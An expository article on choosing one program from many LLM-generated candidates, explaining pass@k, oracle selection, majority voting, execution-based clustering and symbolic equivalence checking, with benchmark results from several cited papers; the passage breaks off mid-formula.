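# Choosing one program from many: why self-consistency falls short of oracle selection in LLM code generation, and what closes the gap

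## Candidate programs, the oracle selector and majority voting

In code generation, a large language model writes a program from a task description, usually written in plain English. The output varies between attempts, so a hundred attempts at the same task may produce some programs that work and many that do not. A common way to get better results without further training is to sample several programs and return one of them, which researchers call best-of-N. Its success depends on how that program is chosen. Self-consistency, or majority voting, returns the answer that most samples share. An oracle selector is a hypothetical perfect selector, so its score is the highest that any selector could reach with the same programs.

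### How one model writes both right and wrong programs

A language model builds a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. This limit is greedy decoding, which produces the same program every time.

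At temperatures above zero, the model picks each token partly at random. Most of these choices are harmless, such as the name of a variable. A few determine whether the program works, such as using "less than" or "less than or equal to", starting a loop at 0 or 1, or reading a vague sentence in the prompt one way or another. The model then writes the rest of the program to fit what it has already written, so an early mistake tends to remain in the finished program.

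Each program in such a batch is an independent draw, because the model generates it from the same description without access to its earlier attempts. But all the draws come from one distribution, so if the model tends to misread the description in a particular way, that misreading will recur across the batch.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, and reported the probability that one sample from its 12-billion-parameter version was correct on each of three small Python problems. The probability was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing an encoding that rotates each group of three characters. On the decoding problem, a hundred independent samples contain at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.995^100,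 or about 39%.

The best sampling temperature depends on how many programs are drawn. For a smaller Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that T = 0.2 gave the best results with one sample per problem, while T = 0.8 was best for getting at least one correct program among a hundred. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps when only one has to be correct but makes the typical sample worse. A batch generated for selection may therefore start from a lower single-sample score, and the selector has to make up that difference before it improves on a single low-temperature sample.

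### What counts as correct

Researchers measure all this on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a way of grading the answers. Five of them recur in work on selection:

- HumanEval+ consists of 164 short Python functions, which the model writes from a signature and a description. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, made it by giving the older HumanEval set about 80 times more tests.
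- MBPP+ consists of short Python exercises at beginner level, with 35 times more tests than the original MBPP according to EvalPlus, the project behind both extended sets.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, with release dates, so that evaluators can keep to problems newer than a model's training data.
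- BIRD, from Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, pairs questions in English with large databases, and the model writes a query in the database language SQL that answers each question.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported issues from real open-source Python projects, and the model edits the project's code to resolve each one.

Every benchmark except BIRD uses hidden tests to decide whether an answer is correct. A test runs the program on some input and checks the result, and neither the model nor the selector has access to the tests in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes that benchmark's two groups of tests: those that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and those that pass before the fix and must still pass after it. BIRD runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares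 the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the results are identical.

"Correct" in this literature therefore means "passes the benchmark's tests", which doesn't guarantee that a program is right. Liu and colleagues show a ChatGPT-written function that should return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its last line converts the sorted list into a set, which loses the order, but the function passed every original HumanEval test. The extended tests cut models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. Weak tests also inflate the oracle's score, since a larger batch of programs is more likely to contain a wrong one that passes.

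SWE-bench Verified has a different weakness, contamination. OpenAI warned in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the problems or their solutions are increasingly leaking into training data, and it recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. Contamination probably matters less for comparing two selectors on the same patches than for ranking models.

### Pass@1, pass@N and the oracle

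The candidate pool is the set of N programs that a model has produced for one problem. If c of them are correct, a program picked at random from the pool is correct with probability c/N. The average of this number over all problems is the single-sample pass@1. An oracle selector succeeds whenever c is at least 1, and the share of problems on which it succeeds is pass@N. Here are four invented problems with pools of ten:

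| Problem | Correct programs in the pool | Random pick | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Selection makes no difference on A or D. The whole gap between 45% and 75% comes from the mixed pools, and two thirds of it comes from C, where correct programs are in the minority.

Papers also use "pass@1" for the score of the single program a selector returns, so it helps to check whether each figure is for a random sample or a selector's choice.

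Between one program and the whole pool lies pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it for each problem from n samples, c of them correct, and then average over problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of all groups of k programs that contain only wrong ones. For problem C and k = 3, there are C(8, 3) = 56 all-wrong groups among C(10, 3) = 120, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. With k = 1 the formula gives c/n, here 0.2. With k = 10 the fraction is zero because only eight programs are wrong, so the result is 1, the same as for the oracle.

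The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased because any three of ten independent samples are themselves three independent samples, and the formula averages over all 120 such groups. The simpler estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 0.49 for the same case and is too low on average. The curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so errors in the estimate of p do not cancel.

Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. Nobody can use such an oracle in practice, since a user who had the full tests would not need a selector. It serves as an upper bound for real selectors, and because that bound rises with the number of samples, N, an oracle score means little without N. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, sampled pools of different sizes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open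 model, on LiveCodeBench. A single sample was correct about 13% of the time throughout, while the oracle reached 23.1% with 5 samples, 27.4% with 10 and 32.4% with 20.

### Generation failure, selection failure and gap recovery

A system that samples many programs and returns one can fail in two ways. In a generation failure, as with problem D, the pool holds no correct program, so no selector can help. Fixing it takes a better model, a better prompt or more samples. In a selection failure, the pool holds a correct program but the selector returns a wrong one.

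The selection gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the selector's accuracy on the same pools, which is the share of problems lost to selection failure. Gap recovery puts a selector's gain on a scale from random choice to perfect choice:

gap recovery = (selector − single sample) / (oracle − single sample)

If a random sample solves 60 of 100 problems on average, a selector solves 70 and the oracle solves 80, then there are 20 generation failures and 10 selection failures. The selection gap is 10 points, and the gap recovery is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%.

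In the Codex results, a version of the model that OpenAI had trained further on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and an oracle with 100 samples reached 77.5%. A selector that returned the program with the highest mean log-probability, meaning the one whose tokens were most likely on average under the model, scored 44.5%, a gap recovery of 17%.

The ratio can be negative, because a selector can do worse than chance. Chen and colleagues found that ranking programs by the sum of their log-probabilities, without averaging over length, could do slightly worse than picking at random. The ratio is also noisy when the oracle scores only slightly higher than a single sample. In the pools of five programs that Cho and colleagues drew from Qwen3-14B on HumanEval+, a random sample scored 84.8% and the oracle 88.4%. That gap is about six of the 164 problems, so one lucky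 choice raises the ratio by about 17 percentage points.

### Self-consistency as a method for reasoning problems

Majority voting came to language models through arithmetic and common-sense questions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model samples many reasoning paths for the same question at a temperature above zero, and a parser extracts the final answer from each one, for instance the number after "The answer is". The method then returns the most common answer, the value of a that maximises Σ 1(a(i) = a), where a(i) is the answer of the i-th sample and 1(…) is one when the two match and zero otherwise.

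In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding gave 40 because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. One sampled path subtracted both stretches from 60, another first placed the second stop at mile 45, and both arrived at 25.

With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole output, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the model assigning nearly the same probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Agreement between samples was the useful signal, and most of the gain came from the first five or ten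 samples.

Majority voting falls short of the oracle even on the kind of task it was designed for. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) drew 8 samples per GSM8K question from PaLM 2-L, a later Google model. A random sample was right 82.9% of the time, the vote 90.4% and the oracle 96.2%, so voting recovered 56% of the gap between random and oracle selection. Greedy decoding scored 85.7%, and with that as the baseline the recovery would be 45%. Comparisons between papers can therefore mislead if their baselines differ.

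The method relies on a hypothesis stated by Wang and colleagues, that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to agree in its final answer more than incorrect reasoning does. This is plausible because a problem has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. The right answer does not need a majority, only more samples than any single wrong answer. Suppose the four invented problems had short answers instead of programs. On problem C, two samples are right and eight are wrong. If the eight wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins with two votes, and the selector matches the oracle at 75%. If just three of them coincide, that wrong answer wins, accuracy drops to 50%, and gap recovery falls from 100% to 17%, even though the model is right equally often in both cases.

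### Why the vote does not carry over to program text

A final answer such as "25" is easy to count. Wang and colleagues limit their method to questions whose answers come from a fixed set, and suggest that it could extend to open-ended text if someone found a good measure of whether two outputs agree. A program is open-ended text in this sense. Consider three Python expressions that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

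- `n * (n + 1) // 2`
- `sum(range(n + 1))`
- `sum(range(n))`

The first two programs are equivalent but share almost no text. The third is nearly identical to the second but wrong, because Python's `range(n)` stops at n − 1. Voting on exact text would give each program one vote, and voting on similar text would be worse because it would group the wrong program with a correct one.

Chen and colleagues scored Codex programs against a reference solution using BLEU, a measure of word overlap from machine translation. Programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved the same. Two independently sampled long programs rarely match character for character even when both are right, so counting exact matches leaves nearly every candidate with a single vote.

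Correct programs behave alike, producing the right output on every valid input. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply Wang's hypothesis to this shared behaviour, assuming that incorrect programs are diverse and that two of them seldom behave alike by chance. Voting on programs then means running them and counting how many behave the same, so the outcome depends on the inputs used.

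## Ways to decide that two programs agree

To count votes, a selector needs a rule for when two programs give the same answer. If the rule separates programs that behave identically, the correct programs split their vote and a smaller group of wrong ones can win. If it joins programs that behave differently, wrong programs add votes to a correct group, or the selector returns one of them as the group's representative. Comparing the programs' text takes the least computation. Running them on some inputs is a better test, and searching all valid inputs for a difference is the most demanding.

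### Same text or same syntax tree

Exact text matching never groups programs that behave differently, but it separates most that behave the same, even two copies of a loop that differ only in variable names. A selector can undo this kind of variation by parsing each program into an abstract syntax tree, which records the operations and their nesting but not the layout. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tried voting on such trees after giving the variables standard names and removing the documentation text. They counted programs with identical trees as the same.

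`n * (n + 1) // 2` and `sum(range(n + 1))` still have different normalised trees, because they compute the same number in different ways. Jiang and colleagues also list the opposite weakness, that the vote cannot distinguish programs with the same structure but different behaviour. That should happen only if the renaming removes a difference that affects behaviour, for instance by replacing both `min` and `max` with the same placeholder.

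On HumanEval+, with 50 programs per problem from each of three Gemini models, the tree vote returned a correct program for 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% of problems. The best rules that ran the programs scored only 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points higher. On problems this short, a model probably writes the same program many times with small changes of wording, which normalisation handles.

Other selectors measure how similar the programs' text is. Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, counted the distinct tokens each program shared with every other program in the pool and returned the one with the highest total. With 25 programs per HumanEval problem from a later Codex model, this raised accuracy from 43.5% for a random pick to 53.9%. Ranking by mean log-probability also gave 53.9%. Token overlap did worse than a random pick in two of the fifteen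 combinations of model and benchmark. Cho and colleagues clustered programs by CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code, and averaged 76.8% on HumanEval+ against 75.4% for a random pick. Both measures can also match a correct program with a wrong one that has similar text.

### Same outputs on a few inputs

Programs can also be compared by running them, which avoids comparing their wording. An execution fingerprint is the list of a program's outputs or errors on a fixed set of inputs, and a behavioural cluster is the set of all programs in the pool that share a fingerprint. Exact clustering returns a program from the largest cluster and doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

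AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, made the method well known. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe these steps:

1. The main model samples up to a million programs for a problem.
2. The system runs them on the example tests in the problem statement and discards those that fail, which removes more than 99%.
3. A second model, which the team trained to write test inputs from problem descriptions, produces new inputs.
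4. The system runs the surviving programs on these inputs and groups those with identical outputs.
5. It submits one program from each cluster, from the largest cluster to the smallest, up to a limit of ten submissions.

With 100,000 samples per problem, the largest model solved 27.7% of the test problems without clustering and 29.6% with it. For a smaller model, clustering made little difference at 1,000 samples (12.4% without, 12.2% with) but raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4% at a million. A large gap to perfect selection remained. All these solve rates are based on ten attempts per problem, so they are not comparable with the score of a single returned program.

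Two programs can have the same fingerprint and still differ on inputs that were not chosen. Suppose two candidates test whether n is prime by looking for a divisor, and one tries the numbers up to and including the square root of n while the other stops just short of it. They agree on 7, 10 and 13, so exact clustering on those inputs puts them in the same cluster. On 9, however, the second program misses the divisor 3 and calls 9 prime. Similarly, two database queries can return the same rows from one database and different rows from another.

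Fingerprints can also differ between two correct programs. If a problem promises a non-empty list and the generated inputs include an empty one, one correct program may return 0 and another may crash. Outputs can also differ because the problem accepts several answers, because a program uses random numbers, or because one program prints 0.3 as 0.30000000000000004. Jiang and colleagues reduce part of this noise by rounding decimals to six places and recording only the type of an error, since its message may vary. Li, Choi and colleagues accepted invalid inputs, reasoning that they can still help group programs. That is reasonable with ten submissions, where a split group uses up one extra attempt, but riskier when the selector returns a single program.

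Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, reached nearly the same rule from statistics. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers had long used in machine translation, treats every candidate in turn as if it were the truth and picks the one with the lowest total loss. Their method, MBR-Exec, picks the program p that minimises

Σ ℓ(p, q), summed over all programs q in the pool,

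where ℓ(p, q) is 0 if p and q give the same output on every input and 1 otherwise. A program's total is then the number of programs outside its cluster, so the largest cluster wins. *DOCE*, a 2024 comparison of execution-based methods, likewise notes that minimum Bayes risk with exact output matching reduces to a majority vote. MBR-Exec differs from plain clustering in its treatment of crashes and ties. A program that fails to run matches no other program, even one that fails in the same way, and ties go to the program with the highest probability under the model.

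With 25 programs per question from an early Codex model, MBR-Exec scored 63.6% on Spider, a benchmark of database queries, compared with 48.5% for an average sample. Much of that gain came simply from running the queries. When Shi and colleagues discarded the queries that failed to run and returned the most likely of the rest, they scored even higher than MBR-Exec.

### Agreement counted input by input

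Exact clustering treats two programs that agree on 49 of 50 inputs like two that agree on none. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, call this strictness "brittle", since one disputed edge case can break up a group of good programs. Shi and colleagues had already tried a softer loss, the share of inputs on which two programs differ. Minimising it is the same as maximising

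S(p) = Σ Σ 1(p(x) = q(x)), summed over all other programs q and all inputs x.

The soft version gives a point for each matching output. Later papers often use "MBR-Exec" to mean this version, although the main results of Shi and colleagues use the strict one.

The two rules can choose different programs from the same pool. Suppose that the task is to return the median of a list, which for a list of even length is the average of the two middle values. Five candidates run on four inputs:

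| Program | How it works | [3, 1, 2] | [5] | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [6, 8] | Cluster size | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | takes the upper middle value | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| B | takes the upper middle value | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| C | correct | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| D | forgets to sort | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| E | returns 0 for lists shorter than two | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

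A and B have identical fingerprints, so exact clustering returns one of them, which is wrong. The soft rule gives C two points each from A and B and three each from D and E, for a total of 10. A and B score 8 each, so the selector returns C, the correct program, even though no other program in the pool behaves exactly like it.

The soft rule can also do worse than exact clustering. If the task had asked for the upper middle value, the same five programs would give the same outputs, but A and B would be right. Exact clustering would then succeed, while the soft rule would return C, which would be wrong. Programs with different bugs still agree on inputs where their bugs do not show, and this partial agreement can outweigh the full agreement of a smaller group of correct programs.

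Jain, Deoras and colleagues put all these rules into one formula, which they call generalised self-consistency. Each candidate's score is its average similarity to all the others, and the rules differ only in how they define similarity. The formula gives Wang and colleagues' vote on reasoning problems if similarity means having the same final answer, and AlphaCode's clusters and strict MBR-Exec if it means having the same outputs on all inputs. Similarity can also be defined as token overlap.

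The paper illustrates this with three programs that should delete certain characters from a string. One deletes the right characters but returns a list, another returns a string but deletes nothing, and the third is correct. On the two properties "returns a string" and "deletes the characters", the correct program agrees once with each of the others and scores 2, while each of the others scores 1. The paper also proves that a candidate with the most common value on every property always has the highest score. When the properties are outputs on inputs, this follows because S is a sum over inputs and the most common output on each input collects the most matches. No program can score higher than one that always gives the most common output, as Program C does. The theorem guarantees that such a program wins the vote, but the program is correct only if the most common output is right on every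 input.

Evidence on which rule works better is mixed. On MBPP, with two or three test inputs per problem, Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between the strict loss and the soft one. *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (2024) uses the soft version on HumanEval because many of the example inputs there are trivial or edge cases. The clearest difference appears on contest problems. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on five contest benchmarks, using two models, pools of 8 and 64 programs, and a budget of 512 generated inputs per problem. The soft version won 18 of the 20 comparisons, with an average lead of 2.8 points for pools of 8 and 1.6 points for pools of 64. With hundreds of inputs, some of them possibly invalid, two correct programs have many chances to differ on at least one,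 and each missed match matters more in a pool of eight.

Counting input by input also matters for deciding when to stop sampling. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) draw programs one at a time and stop once the leading answer is very likely to stay ahead. They noticed that comparing whole fingerprints can overstate disagreement, since a different output on one input is enough to make two fingerprints differ. So they estimate the leader's chance of staying ahead separately for each input, and stop when the geometric mean of these chances passes a threshold such as 95%. On four code benchmarks, this method averaged 174 programs per problem and 35.6% accuracy, compared with 313 programs and 35.2% accuracy for the fixed budget.

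### The Semantic Voting experiments

Jiang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of voting rules for code. They used three Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite), each at three settings for how much it reasons before answering, on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. That makes 18 configurations. For each problem a model wrote 50 programs at temperature 0.8 and, separately, 50 test inputs. To get varied inputs, the model first listed ten kinds of input, such as "a sorted list with duplicates", and then wrote five examples of each. All the voting rules then worked from the same programs and inputs:

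- The all-or-nothing vote discards every program that raises an error on any input, groups the rest by their outputs and returns the shortest program from the largest group.
- SemanticVote, the paper's own rule, clusters by fingerprint and counts an error as one more kind of output. It returns the shortest program from the largest cluster that ran without errors, or from the largest cluster of any kind if every cluster has errors.
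- Weighted voting groups programs by their outputs and weights each vote by the share of inputs on which the program ran successfully.
- MBR-Exec is the soft, input-by-input version, in which two errors of the same type also count as a match.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved at the lowest reasoning setting. "First valid sample" is the first program in the pool without a syntax error.

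| Benchmark and model | First valid sample | All-or-nothing | Weighted | MBR-Exec | SemanticVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, 3.1 Pro | 97.0 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| HumanEval+, 3 Flash | 96.3 | 64.6 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| HumanEval+, 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.9 | 51.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| MBPP+, 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 77.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| MBPP+, 3 Flash | 95.5 | 59.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
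| MBPP+, 3.1 Flash Lite | 91.0 | 39.4 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 90.7 |

Across the 18 configurations, the all-or-nothing vote scored 19 to 52 points below the best of the other three rules. Because the all-or-nothing vote also runs the programs, this gap does not measure what running them adds to voting. The all-or-nothing vote also did far worse than taking the first valid program, which no sensible vote should do. The cause is its rule about errors, which discards any program that crashes on any of the 50 inputs. The prompt for generating the inputs suggested edge cases such as empty values and `None`, and a correct program may well crash on an input that the problem never allows. If every program crashes at least once, the vote returns no answer. When some programs survive, it follows almost the same steps as SemanticVote, so most of the gap probably comes from problems on which none survived.

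Dropping every program that fails on any input does much less harm when the inputs are valid, because a crash is then evidence of a bug. Launer and colleagues also use this filter, but they run the programs on the benchmark's own inputs.

Despite its name, the paper's "Best-of-N" column gives the score of the first valid sample, which is roughly what one draw from the model achieves. Voting improves little on that baseline. On MBPP+, the best behavioural rule beat the first valid sample in five of nine configurations, tied in one and lost in three, with differences from −1.4 to +0.6 points. On HumanEval+, the differences ranged from −1.2 to +2.4 points, although there Jiang and colleagues reused one baseline run for all reasoning settings. With 3 Flash on MBPP+ at the medium and high settings, greedy decoding scored 95.2%, while weighted voting, MBR-Exec and SemanticVote scored between 91.0%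 and 92.3%.

The choice among the three behavioural rules made little difference. SemanticVote scored between 0.79 points lower and 0.61 points higher than weighted voting, and between 0.61 points lower and 1.22 points higher than MBR-Exec. Jiang and colleagues resampled the problems 10,000 times and found none of these differences significant. The benchmarks are easy enough that the best rules already solve more than 90% of the problems, which leaves little room for a better rule to score higher, and one problem on HumanEval+ is worth 0.6 points. The finding is therefore compatible with soft counting's lead on Ma and colleagues' harder contest problems.

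The choice of inputs mattered more. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues fixed pools of 100 programs and changed only the source of the inputs. The table gives SemanticVote's scores on HumanEval+, restricted to problems for which all four sources produced inputs:

| Source of inputs | 3.1 Pro, low | 3 Flash, medium | 3.1 Flash Lite, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes examples | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
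| Model writes inputs directly | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Random values of the right type | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Only the examples in the problem | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

With the same model and input source, the three rules scored within 1.4 points of each other, whereas changing the input source changed a rule's score by up to 11.3 points. The number of inputs mattered less than their source. With 3 Flash at medium reasoning, SemanticVote scored 95.1% with 5 inputs, 96.3% with 10 and 97.0% with 30 or 50.

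Selection failures were rare, averaging 1.5% to 2.7% of problems, compared with 2.8% to 3.9% for generation failures. A typical problem produced fewer than two clusters, and the largest contained 38 to 48 of the 50 programs. SemanticVote made 119 selection errors across all configurations. These errors came from 52 different problems, 34 of which recurred in two or more configurations. The largest cluster on the failed problems averaged only 25.6 programs, so a small majority was a warning sign. Greedy decoding solved 88 of the 119 failed cases.

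### Equivalence on all valid inputs

In the strongest sense, two programs agree if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that they have the same outcome on every valid input. The outcome includes the return value, any error and any change to the input data. No method can decide this for all pairs of programs, but a computer can search systematically for an input on which two programs differ. Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning, a selector by Cho and colleagues, does this.

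It relies on symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values. When the program reaches a test such as `x > 0`, the tool follows both branches and records the condition that leads to each. A constraint solver then looks for concrete values that meet all the conditions along a path. To compare two programs, the tool asks the solver for an input x such that

x is valid, x leads down this path, and the two outcomes on x differ.

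If the solver finds an input on which the two programs' outputs differ, the programs are not equivalent. If it finds none within the time limits (15 seconds per condition and about 4 seconds per path), the selector counts them as equivalent.

The full procedure first removes programs that fail the examples in the problem statement. It then compares the remaining programs, one at a time, with a representative of each group, starting with the largest group. A program joins the first group whose representative it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. Finally, the selector returns the representative of the largest group. Comparing only with representatives saves time, but the result can depend on the order of the programs.

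One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the largest product of any non-empty selection from a list of 1 to 13 numbers between −9 and 9. The selector reads these limits from the problem and passes them to the solver. All ten sampled programs passed the public examples. When the tool compared the first two programs, it found the input `nums = [0, 0, -1]`, on which one returned 0 and the other returned 1. No selection from that list has a product of 1, so the second program was wrong. The ten programs formed four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

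Cho and colleagues tested the method with seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. They used HumanEval+ and the 438 LiveCodeBench problems whose solution is a function with typed inputs, which their tool requires. With ten programs per problem, the averages were:

| Benchmark | Random sample | Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning | Oracle | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 82.6% | 87.3% | 60% |
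| LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 64.7% | 70.4% | 59% |

Much of the gain comes from the filter on public examples, which involves no symbolic execution. Removing it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on HumanEval+, more than half of the gain there, and by 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench, about half. The filter mainly prevents wrong majorities. Without it, the number of problems where most programs in the largest group were wrong rose from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench, summed over the seven models. The filter also complicates the comparison with CodeT, which votes with model-written tests and averaged 79.3% on HumanEval+ and 61.1% on LiveCodeBench. Symbolic partitioning beats CodeT with the filter but scores slightly lower without it (78.1% and 60.7%), and Cho and colleagues describe no such filter for CodeT.

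More exact comparisons did not always lead to better choices, either. Cho and colleagues measured how often the tool judged a pair of programs correctly, counting two correct programs as equivalent and a correct and a wrong one as different. On LiveCodeBench, telling the solver the limits on valid inputs raised this accuracy from 72.1% to 86.6%, because the solver stopped separating correct programs over inputs outside those limits. The accuracy of the final choice rose only from 64.6% to 64.7%, apparently because the largest group tends to stay the largest even when the tool wrongly splits off some of its members.

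The method can still group programs wrongly. Two programs that differ only on a path beyond the time limit end up in one group, and limits that the problem implies without listing them can lead the solver to invalid inputs, which separate programs that are both correct. Cho and colleagues examined the 8,969 pools that contained at least two correct programs, across all models, both benchmarks and pool sizes of 5, 10 and 20. In 505 of these pools (5.63%), they found at least one of two faults. The largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs in 334 pools, and it contained a correct program but had a wrong one as its representative in 303. Both faults occurred in 132. The 5.63% excludes every pool with exactly one correct program, where that program has no other correct program to agree with, so it is not the full rate of selection failure.

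## How far majority voting falls short of the oracle

*Universal Self-Consistency* (Chen et al., 2023) compared majority voting with the oracle on the same 8 samples per task. gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, wrote programs for BIRD's database questions and for ARCADE's Python tasks from data science notebooks. The voting method discarded programs with invalid syntax, ran the rest and returned one with the most common result. The table also includes MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, for which PaLM 2-L wrote the samples and the vote counted final answers.

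| Benchmark | Random sample | Vote | Oracle | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 41.9% | 45.6% | 53.3% | 32% |
| ARCADE | 26.8% | 30.3% | 40.5% | 26% |
| MATH | 28.0% | 37.9% | 57.2% | 34% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the same kind of vote recovered 56%. The ARCADE vote used heuristics to treat slightly different outputs as equal, but this added only half a point to the 29.8% scored by a vote that required exact matches.

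Universal self-consistency, the method the paper is named for, gives the model all eight programs in one prompt, without their outputs, and has it pick the most consistent one. It scored 45.5% on BIRD and 30.1% on ARCADE, almost the same as the vote. Two very different ways of measuring consistency fell about equally short of the oracle, so the limit probably comes from choosing by consistency. Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that the most consistent answer need not be the best one.

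### Functional Majority Voting and training on the vote

Functional Majority Voting, the input-by-input vote of Launer and colleagues, recovered more of the gap. They drew 64 programs per LiveCodeBench problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. A random sample solved 30.8% of the problems, the vote 41.2% and the oracle 48.9%. The vote gained 10.4 of the 18.1 available points, a gap recovery of about 57%, and left a selection gap of 7.7 points. The standard errors on the first two scores are 3 to 4 points, so the 57% is a rough estimate.

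It may also be too favourable for a deployed system. Launer and colleagues ran the programs on the benchmark's own test inputs, without the expected outputs, to study the vote separately from the quality of the inputs. Contest organisers design such inputs to expose wrong programs, and someone using a coding model on a new task doesn't have them. But generated inputs are not always worse. On problems from USACO, an American programming olympiad, Ma and colleagues found that voting worked better with inputs from a model they had trained to write them than with the official test cases.

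Since the vote beats a single sample, a model might improve by learning from its own votes. Launer and colleagues tested this with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the benchmark problems without their answers. The model wrote many programs for each problem, and their votes determined the target outputs. Programs that reproduced the targets got a reward of 1, and all others got 0. In one version, the targets were the outputs of the winning program. In the other, they were the most common output for each input, so possibly no single program produced all of them.

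Across four training runs, the single-sample score rose from 30.8% to 34.4–36.9%, while the oracle score fell from 48.9% to 44.2–46.6% and the majority-vote score fell from 41.2% to 38.9–40.5%. Each fall is close to the margin of error, but all four runs moved in the same direction. Training made the model more likely to write the program that the vote would have chosen, and there is no sign that it learned to solve new problems. Launer and colleagues blame wrong programs that agree. A wrong target does little harm when few samples match it, but when many samples make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake.

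### Why the gap grows with the number of samples

Suppose that each sample solves a given problem with probability p. The oracle then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 for any p above zero. The vote approaches the model's most likely behaviour, so extra samples help only if that behaviour is correct. The table shows this for two invented problems on which all wrong programs behave alike:

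| Samples | Vote, p = 0.6 | Vote, p = 0.4 | Average vote | Average oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 50% | 96% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 50% | 100% |

On real problems, majority voting usually becomes somewhat more accurate as more programs are sampled, because wrong programs differ from one another. Accuracy levels off once the most common behaviour is clear for most problems.

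In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. The oracle score, which they call coverage, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from majority voting, a trained scorer or a vote weighted by that scorer was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Coverage of programming tasks also kept growing. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, went from 0.02% on AlphaCode's contest problems with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% to 56% with 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real software projects. For most models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit the coverage c after k samples with

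log c ≈ a · k^b

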